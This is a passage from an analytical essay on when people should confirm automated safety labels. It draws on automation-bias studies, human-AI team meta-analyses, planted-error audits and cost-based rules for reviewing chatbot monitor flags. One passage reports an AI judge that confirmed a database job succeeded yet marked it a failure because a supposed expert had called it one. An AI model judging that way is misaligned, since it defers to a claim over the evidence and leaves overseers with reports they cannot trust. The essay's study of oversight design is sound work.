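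Both effects can occur in the same programme. Suppose that radiologists find 74 of 100 cancers without AI. An AI then marks 90 of the 100, and radiologists find 85% of the marked cancers but only four of the ten unmarked ones. Without the AI, they would have found seven of those ten. They now find about 80 cancers in total, so the programme is better overall, but three women miss an early diagnosis because of automation bias.

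The AI's output also had a different role in MASAI, where it determined how many people read a scan and where they might look. A radiologist still had to decide in every case whether the woman needed further tests. The trial had no group without human readers, so it can't show how much the human readings contributed. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone was no worse at detecting cancer than two radiologists, within the margin set for the study. Two radiologists plus AI as a third reader, whose results they couldn't see, did better than two radiologists alone.

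### From mammograms to chatbot conversations

People have followed wrong automated suggestions when flying simulators, reading scans, labelling quotations and reporting illegal posts. Safety reviewers probably do so too, but none of these experiments tested trained reviewers on a company's live flags. The size of the effect on them is unknown, so the 20% and 46% from these experiments should not be applied to a chatbot company.

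MASAI's benefits are harder to transfer to monitoring AI outputs. Researchers can usually count missed cancers within a few years because the patients fall ill. A company may never see any sign that its chatbot helped with a fraud, so it can't check how well its monitor sorted outputs by waiting for harm to appear. Radiologists also have years of training and a fairly settled definition of cancer, while reviewers of AI outputs often apply a policy that has changed in the past year.

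The largest difference is that a radiologist read every low-scoring case in MASAI, whereas chatbot companies leave nearly all their unflagged conversations unread. MASAI therefore supports using a monitor's score to decide which flags get a second reader, but not closing low-priority flags unread. Applying even the first use to text is an inference that would need its own trial.

### Comparing a person and an AI with the better of the two

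Human confirmation can also make labels worse if the software is the better judge. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations, with a small correction for small samples:

g ≈ (average of the combination − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

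Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives a gain of 0.46 when people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But it reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers only generative AI. For that paper, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, and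 these varied widely. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the agents may have affected the estimates.

Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits MASAI, where the AI sorted the scans and radiologists judged them. It also suggests that reviewers who can see the user's earlier conversations would help more by using that context, which the classifier lacks, than by repeating the classifier's work. The classifier may already be more accurate than they are at labeling a single exchange.

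People can also make the combined result worse by rejecting good suggestions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research by Agarwal and colleagues in which people gave too little weight to AI that was right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, people adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Telling them to trust the AI less would probably have lowered both numbers. To improve the labels, a remedy has to help people tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

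### Rare errors and lost skill

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later tests that found the same pattern in mammograms, luggage scans and road hazards.

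Caruso, Fox and colleagues explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) that people who rarely see a target mainly demand more evidence before reporting one, while their ability to recognise it stays about the same. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of violations and wrongly marks 10% of harmless cases. If the reviewer's threshold for reporting rises by half a standard deviation and their ability doesn't change, they catch 78% of violations and wrongly mark about 4% of harmless cases. Professional radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices.

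For a chatbot company, the problem is probably worst in audits of the cases that the second monitor dismissed. In the hypothetical service from the discussion of thresholds, only about one in 520 of those cases is a violation, compared with nearly half of the cases in the review queue. If auditors overlooked 30% of the violations among the dismissed cases, they would estimate 67 missed violations a day instead of 95.

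Reviewers may be more likely to miss a monitor's wrong labels when the monitor is more accurate, because those labels become rarer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Applying this to safety reviewers is an inference, since most research on rare targets concerns images, while a safety reviewer has to follow an argument or a story.

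Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people missed more rare targets when they were told after each case whether they had been right. After a long run of correct "nothing here" answers, they apparently learned to expect nothing. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead counted more things as members of the category as real examples became rarer. Safety reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so they might count more outputs as violations during weeks when real violations are rare.

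Relying on software may also weaken the skill needed to check it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth dropped from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. People who rated facts for Google DeepMind, however, got better with practice. Raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between two rounds, although the same pool had worked with AI assistance in between. A company can find out whether its own staff are losing or gaining skill by having them judge some cases without labels every month.

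### Testing the remedies

Telling people to check everything seems to do little. In a second experiment, Skitka told some of 144 students that they must verify the aid's instructions, and displayed the word "Verify" beside every instruction for half of them. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. A short lesson about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but had no effect on the number of events they missed when the aid gave no prompt.

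A second person didn't help either, but this was a poor test of independent review because both people watched the same display and the second was also doing multiplication problems. An AI checker isn't automatically independent. In one test from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge confirmed that a program had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly, yet marked the job as a failure because a supposed expert had already called it one.

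Asking people to decide before they see the automated suggestion has better support. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes a test in which showing a computer's marks after people had examined the mammogram changed how they searched. Deciding first should mainly affect commission errors.

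Jain and colleagues tested what to show people who check an AI judge. The judge searched the web and decided whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini model was accurate. It was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, however, a majority vote of several people got 71.3% right, compared with 60.5% for the judge. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

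Raters then saw different parts of the judge's output for the difficult sentences. Although the judge's confidence was useful for deciding which sentences people should read, people who saw it together with the verdict did worse than unaided raters on sentences the judge had got wrong. After raters had gained more practice, showing them the verdict, confidence and reasoning together lowered their overall accuracy.

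When people saw the judge's reasoning along with its verdict, they did better when the judge was right and worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Showing them only the search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the judge had got right and did no measurable harm on the others. With a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence, the whole system reached 91.3% accuracy. The benefit disappeared in a later round with more practised raters, so an operator would have to keep testing for it.

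Other experiments also give reason to doubt that explanations help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that wrong labels misled both tutors and online workers, with or without an explanation. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the display for people checking an AI agent's work. With the new display, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't measurably more accurate.

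By contrast, Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that AI helped people more in experiments where it gave explanations. This may be because the AI was usually right in those experiments. If so, persuading people to follow it would improve their average performance but also make its rare mistakes harder to catch.

Planting known examples in the work can help people find rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of the displays. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 displays with a known T and told them afterwards that it had been there. False alarms stayed rare. Many other remedies had failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at.

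The planted targets worked mainly by making people believe that the target was common, and the benefit depended on how often the planted target matched the real one. For AI outputs, planted threats would probably help reviewers notice threats but do little to help them notice fraud. This experiment planted targets, while a company that wants to reduce commission errors would plant wrong labels. Planting wrong labels would measure how careful reviewers are, but it seems that no one has tested whether it also makes them more careful.

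There seems to be no good experiment on whether rotating reviewers between tasks reduces automation bias. The nearest evidence is on workload. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that neither expertise nor simple practice prevents this. There is therefore better support for giving reviewers fewer things to do at once than for rotating them.

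### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

A high acceptance rate does not prove that the software is accurate, even if an operator presents it that way. A reviewer who barely reads could accept 98% of the labels from a bad classifier.

| | Accurate software, careful reviewer | Poor software, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Labels reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 20 | 20 |
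| Labels accepted | 980 (98%) | 980 (98%) |
| Wrong labels accepted | 0 | 180 |

Planted errors distinguish the two. If the operator slips in 100 labels that it knows are wrong, the careful reviewer rejects all of them and the inattentive one rejects about 10. For a reviewer who never rejects a correct label, the earlier correction for an AI judge's errors then simplifies to

share of wrong labels = override rate / share of planted errors rejected

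If the override rate is 2%, the software's estimated error rate is 2% with the careful reviewer and 20% with the inattentive one. The second estimate is rough because a reviewer who rejects 10 of 100 planted errors probably has a true rejection rate between about 5.5% and 17%. The software could therefore be wrong 11% to 36% of the time. A careful reviewer produces better labels and a much more precise estimate of the software's error rate.

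The operator should also plant some labels it knows are correct. If the inattentive reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of correct labels, nearly half of the overrides are mistakes, and the estimated share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 11%. A rise in the override rate can mean that the reviewer has become more careful, more careless or more distrustful.

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). If a tenth of ordinary drafts contained an error and physicians caught 30% of those, they would still accept 97% of the drafts.

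Airports already run such tests on their luggage screeners. Becker and colleagues describe a system, required in many countries, that adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below the standard have to retrain.

The quality of the test depends on its planted errors. A reviewer who notices that a recipe is wrongly labelled "terrorism" may still accept "incitement" for a post that is hate speech, and the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues suggests that such nearly correct labels do the most harm. The best errors to plant are mistakes the classifier has actually made, found by people who judged the cases without seeing its label. Reviewers may also learn to recognise reused cases, so the operator needs a steady supply of new ones. The operator also needs a way to remove the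 planted labels before they affect a user's account.

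## Deciding which automated labels need human confirmation

Careless reviewers leave wrong labels in place, and even careful ones reject some correct labels, so an operator has to choose which labels are worth a person's time. The main options are to confirm every label, to confirm only those with serious effects, to let the software act and have people review appeals, and to audit samples instead of individual cases.

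### Four positions

Courts come closest to confirming every label. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to use it in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion and could disagree with the score. The best argument for having a person review every score is that a score omits facts that matter in particular cases, and nobody knows beforehand which cases those are. But a chatbot company that confirmed every label would also have to review the conversations labeled "harmless". The hypothetical service from the discussion of thresholds would need about 139,000 reviewers to confirm its labels for 10 million conversations a day.

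Many lawmakers ask for human review only where a decision has serious effects. The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and Washington State requires meaningful human review of high-impact decisions that use facial recognition. Reviewers can then spend their time where a mistake would do the most damage. But someone has to decide in advance which labels are serious, and a label that puts a case low in a queue can seem minor until the case turns out to be a real threat.

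The main reason to let software act first is speed. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) uses the word "delegate" for an AI that acts without a person reviewing its choice, and notes that this is the only workable option when conferring before each action would take too long. Appeals then direct reviewers to the cases where somebody objects, often with facts that the software lacked.

Green objects that appeals begin after the harm, and that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal. Suppose the service wrongly bans 1,000 people in a day. If half of them appeal and reviewers correct 80% of those mistakes, 400 people get their accounts back. Equally accurate reviewers who read every case before the ban would have prevented 800 of the wrong bans. Outsiders also can't easily check how well appeals work. Rao and colleagues cite research that found little public information on how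 AI developers respond to policy violations or whether they offer appeals.

People can audit a sample of the labels to check the monitor rather than to decide individual cases. Jain and colleagues expect humans to keep this role, because even a company that leaves all its rating to AI will need human judgements to evaluate the AI raters. An audit takes far less work than full review, but it doesn't help anyone whose case falls outside the sample.

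### Green's and Elish's objections to human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that most research contradicts their central assumption that people can do so. People err both by accepting algorithms' wrong outputs and by overriding correct ones. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, while American judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing.

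Green also argues that ineffective oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he himself had put the system's error rate at 96%. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using a tool that is so unreliable that people must often override it.

Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm. This proposal supports auditing a monitor before relying on reviewers to correct it, but goes further by also letting the public reject the monitor.

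One reply is that the evidence is mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) accepts much of the criticism and tries to identify when oversight succeeds. Green also mentions that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

How well reviewers do also depends on the task. Many of Green's examples involve predicting what a person will do, which people do poorly with or without software. Comparing a flagged chat with a written rule is easier. But this doesn't answer the argument about legitimacy, because if the policy is unjust, careful reviewers would only enforce it more accurately.

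*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes situations in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is one of Elish's main examples. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on other readings, which misled them into shutting off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error, although the designers had left out the indicator and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

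A safety reviewer could end up in the same position. If a company allows five minutes per case and hides half the conversation, the reviewer's name on a wrongful ban is weak evidence of who caused it. But blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI's leaders of overruling the safety team. Removing the reviewer wouldn't make responsibility any clearer. Recording who set the threshold, the time limit and the policy, as well as who confirmed the label, would help more.

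### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

Recent research suggests combining these positions by letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and giving people the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports the most thorough test. The researchers first had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements as true or false. They showed GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which they had adjusted to match how often such statements really were true.

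When the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been more accurate if they had followed it. Between those values, people were more accurate than the AI. At 50%, where the AI could only guess, they were right 62% of the time. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those where it was most uncertain.

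The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, then tested them on new participants.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

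People who decided every case with the AI's estimate in view were slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Dividing the cases between people and the AI was more accurate than either approach, and showing people the estimate for their share of the cases made no detectable difference. An operator could therefore hide the label from reviewers of uncertain cases with little loss of accuracy.

An earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal and other colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes its finding that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can be corrected, each case should usually go to either a person or the AI, not both.

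The benefit shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, would cut the share of statements sent to people from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people instead saw the newer model's estimate and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would drop from 86.4% to 83.0%. These predictions assume people would respond to the new model as they did to the old one in 2024. The participants were also untrained, the statements were politically neutral, and both kinds of error counted equally, which is rarely true of safety decisions.

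The method also needs a confidence score that reflects how likely the AI's label is to be correct. Jain and colleagues asked their AI judge the same question 50 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence score. Using this score to divide cases between the AI and people helped at a range of cut-offs, partly because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on cases that were hard for the AI.

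An AI's confidence isn't always so useful. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 expert quiz players teamed up with 16 AI agents over 24 matches. The teams did better than people or AI alone, but when a person and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance as a guide to which was right. An operator should therefore check how reliable the confidence score is on cases where reviewers and the software disagree, since those are the cases the score is needed for.

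### A decision rule

An operator can weigh unequal costs with a simple rule. Suppose the software will act on a label unless a reviewer overturns it. Let p be the chance that the label is right, d the share of wrong labels that the reviewer overturns, and m the share of right labels that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review pays when

(1 − p) · d · (cost of a wrongful action) > (cost of review) + p · m · (cost of a missed violation)

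The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the reviewer's time plus the harm from violations the reviewer misses. Suppose we assign 200 to a wrongful action, 5 to a review and 1,000 to a missed violation. The units don't matter, and all the numbers are invented, though 0.46 is the precision of the hypothetical service's flags after the second monitor.

| Chance the label is right | Reviewer | Harm prevented | Cost of reviewing | Net gain per case |
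|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | Careful (d = 0.8, m = 0.1) | 86.4 | 51.0 | 35.4 |
| 0.46 | Deferential (d = 0.2, m = 0.02) | 21.6 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | Careful (d = 0.8, m = 0.1) | 1.6 | 104.0 | −102.4 |

The deferential reviewer still helps, but only about a fifth as much as the careful one. When the label is 99% likely to be right, the careful reviewer does real damage. Reading time accounts for only 5 of the 104 lost, and the other 99 comes from violations that the reviewer wrongly dismisses.

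Requiring a second person to agree before anyone overturns a label may therefore help. Green notes that some agencies already require a supervisor's approval for overrides, and recommends testing whether it helps. If two careful reviewers make independent mistakes, together they overturn 64% of wrong labels but only 1% of right ones. At p = 0.46, the net gain per case rises from about 35 to 57 after accounting for the extra readings. If half of each reviewer's mistakes come from cases that everyone misreads, the gain is still about 45.

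The rule works better on groups of cases with similar scores than on an average. With these costs and one careful reviewer, review is better than automatic action when the label has less than about a 60% chance of being right. If a case has less than about a 5% chance of being a violation, leaving it alone costs less than having someone read it. Reviewers should therefore get the cases between 5% and 60%, while the software acts on those above and clears those below. Both limits would change if the costs were different.

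### What the rule leaves out

Some people object to a machine judging them even when the machine is right. Green cites research in which people found this dehumanising, and philosophical work arguing that fair treatment requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context. This is a reason to have a person read some cases even if accuracy doesn't improve, though a quick click on "confirm" hardly counts as human judgement. Some users, however, would rather have software judge a private conversation than have a stranger read it.

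The rule also leaves out accountability. A banned user, a court or a regulator may need somebody to explain the decision, and a reviewer who has read the case can give a better explanation than a score provides. This helps only if the reviewer could have decided otherwise. If not, the company has created what Elish calls a crumple zone, where the reviewer may be blamed for a decision they couldn't change.

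Estimates of d can be too high when the reviewer's errors are correlated with the classifier's. A reviewer might overturn 80% of obviously wrong labels but only 30% of the classifier's real mistakes, because both find the same cases confusing. At p = 0.46, the lower rate would turn the gain of 35 into a loss of about 19. This is another reason to measure d by planting the classifier's own mistakes.

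Finally, reviews produce fresh labels, which the operator needs to estimate p. If nobody reads the cases labelled with 99% confidence, their accuracy could fall from 99% to 90%, and wrongful actions could rise tenfold, without anyone noticing. An audit can prevent this. If an auditor's disagreement leads to a second reading instead of reversing the action, the audit takes little more than the reading time and avoids most of the 104 in the table.

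### Five actions

How much confirmation an action needs depends largely on whether the operator can undo it and how long it can wait.

| Action | Can the operator undo it? | How long can it wait? | When a person should confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one reply | Yes | Seconds | Not case by case; audit samples |
| Lowering a case's priority | Yes, until harm occurs | Depends on the threat | Before the change, for possible threats to life; otherwise samples |
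| Banning an account | Mostly | Hours, with a temporary suspension | Before a permanent ban |
| Calling the police | No | Minutes to days | Always before the call |
| Publishing an incident's severity | Only partly, because others copy the record | Days or weeks | Before publication |

If the harm to the user from wrongly blocking one reply is scored at 2 and the burden of a human review at 5, confirmation isn't worthwhile however inaccurate the monitor is. Review would also expose the conversation to a stranger and make the user wait. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for workplace chatbots that first tries to rewrite or regenerate a bad reply, and involves a person only if that fails.

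That order makes sense, but the monitor has to be good enough to act alone. The paper's introduction reports a false positive rate under 12% for SafeGPT, but the system wrongly flagged 78.6% of harmless cases in an artificial set of workplace scenarios. No operator could fix that by reviewing blocks one at a time. Audits should also compare results across languages and groups of users, because even a minor block becomes a serious burden when someone encounters it every day.

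**Lowering a case's priority.** The costs are reversed here. Setting aside a real violation costs 1,000, while keeping a harmless case in the queue costs only 5, for another reading. With the careful reviewer, confirmation is worthwhile if more than about 0.7% of the low-priority labels are wrong. A low-priority label that is 99% likely to be right is therefore worth confirming, although confirming an equally reliable violation label would lose 102.

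If setting aside a real threat to life costs 500,000, confirmation is worthwhile even when only 1 label in 70,000 is wrong. A person should therefore read anything flagged as a possible threat to life before it moves down the queue. Neither the user nor the possible victim knows about a low priority, so nobody will appeal against it. A time limit would also help keep cases from staying at the bottom indefinitely. For spam, checking a sample of the labels is enough.

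**Banning an account.** A wrongly banned user can get the account back, but may lose days of work first. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. Since software can suspend an account within seconds, a permanent ban can wait for a reviewer. The rule clearly favours review when labels are right 46% of the time. An exact match with a known abuse image is much more reliable, so the software can suspend the account at once and a person can check the match before the company reports the user.

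**Calling the police.** Nobody can fully undo a police report, as the Brazilian farmer's time in custody shows. Suppose that 2% of flags for violence reveal a credible threat, a wrongful report costs 20,000 and a missed threat costs 500,000. Reporting every flag would cost an average of 19,600 per flag, and ignoring them all would cost 10,000. If a specialist spent an hour on each flag, at a cost of 60, and rejected 98% of the false alarms but also 20% of the real threats, the average would fall to about 2,450.

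Most of the remaining harm comes from threats that the specialist rejects, so a second specialist should reread those that came closest to being reported. Deciding whether to report a threat also needs the most discretion, and Green would leave such decisions mainly or entirely to people, even if the software is reliable.

Urgency is a reason to have trained people on duty at all hours rather than let software decide whether to contact the police. OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, an opinion piece, argues that OpenAI should alert the police sooner, without waiting for an imminent threat. If a company lowers its threshold, a larger share of the cases it considers referring will be harmless, so human confirmation becomes more valuable. Confirmation also protects privacy, because a reviewer who dismisses a false alarm keeps a private conversation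 out of a police file.

An incident's automated severity label is worth confirming before a public database publishes it, because researchers may copy an error before the database corrects it. Confirmation takes little effort, and it rarely intrudes on anyone's privacy because the source is often a published news article. Reviewers need a written definition of each severity level, since Rao and colleagues report that every incident database uses its own criteria. An incident labeled "severe" in one may be "moderate" in another even if people have confirmed both labels. A database that has to publish before anyone has checked the label can mark the entry as unconfirmed.

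### The cases that software clears

Most of these procedures start with a flag. Suppose the hypothetical service has a person confirm every flag that survives its second monitor, and acts only on confirmed flags. It could then truthfully say that a person had approved every action it took.

| Conversations in a day | Total | Violations among them | Read by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flagged | 9,949,055 | 50 | None |
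| Flagged, then cleared by the second monitor | 49,090 | 95 | None |
| Sent to reviewers | 1,855 | 855 | All |

Over 99.98% of the conversations, including 145 violations, would get no human review. Clearing a conversation is also a decision, and the software would always make it without human confirmation.

Confirming flags can't recover any of those 145 violations, because a reviewer can only cancel actions that the software proposed. The careful reviewer would cancel 800 of the 1,000 wrongful actions but would also dismiss about 86 real violations. The service would catch about 77% of all violations, down from 85.5% without the reviewer. If the service retrained its monitor only on confirmed flags, the new monitor would learn nothing from the violations the old one missed.

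Dividing cases by confidence helps a little, because people also review some of the cases that the software would have cleared with low confidence. Under the invented costs, reviewers should read any cleared conversation with at least a 5% chance of being a violation. The conversations that the second monitor cleared have an average chance of only about 0.2%, so reading all of them would take 682 reviewers and cost more than it saved. For the cleared conversations that reviewers don't otherwise read, the operator has to rely on random samples.

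Reviewing those samples intrudes on people's privacy in a way that reviewing flags doesn't, because nearly everyone whose conversation a reviewer opens has done nothing wrong. Someone at the workshops Rao and colleagues describe raised the difficulty of keeping a system transparent without invading users' privacy. An operator can reduce the intrusion by removing names, showing reviewers only as much of the conversation as they need, and barring them from using the sample for anything except measuring the monitor, unless they find a serious threat.
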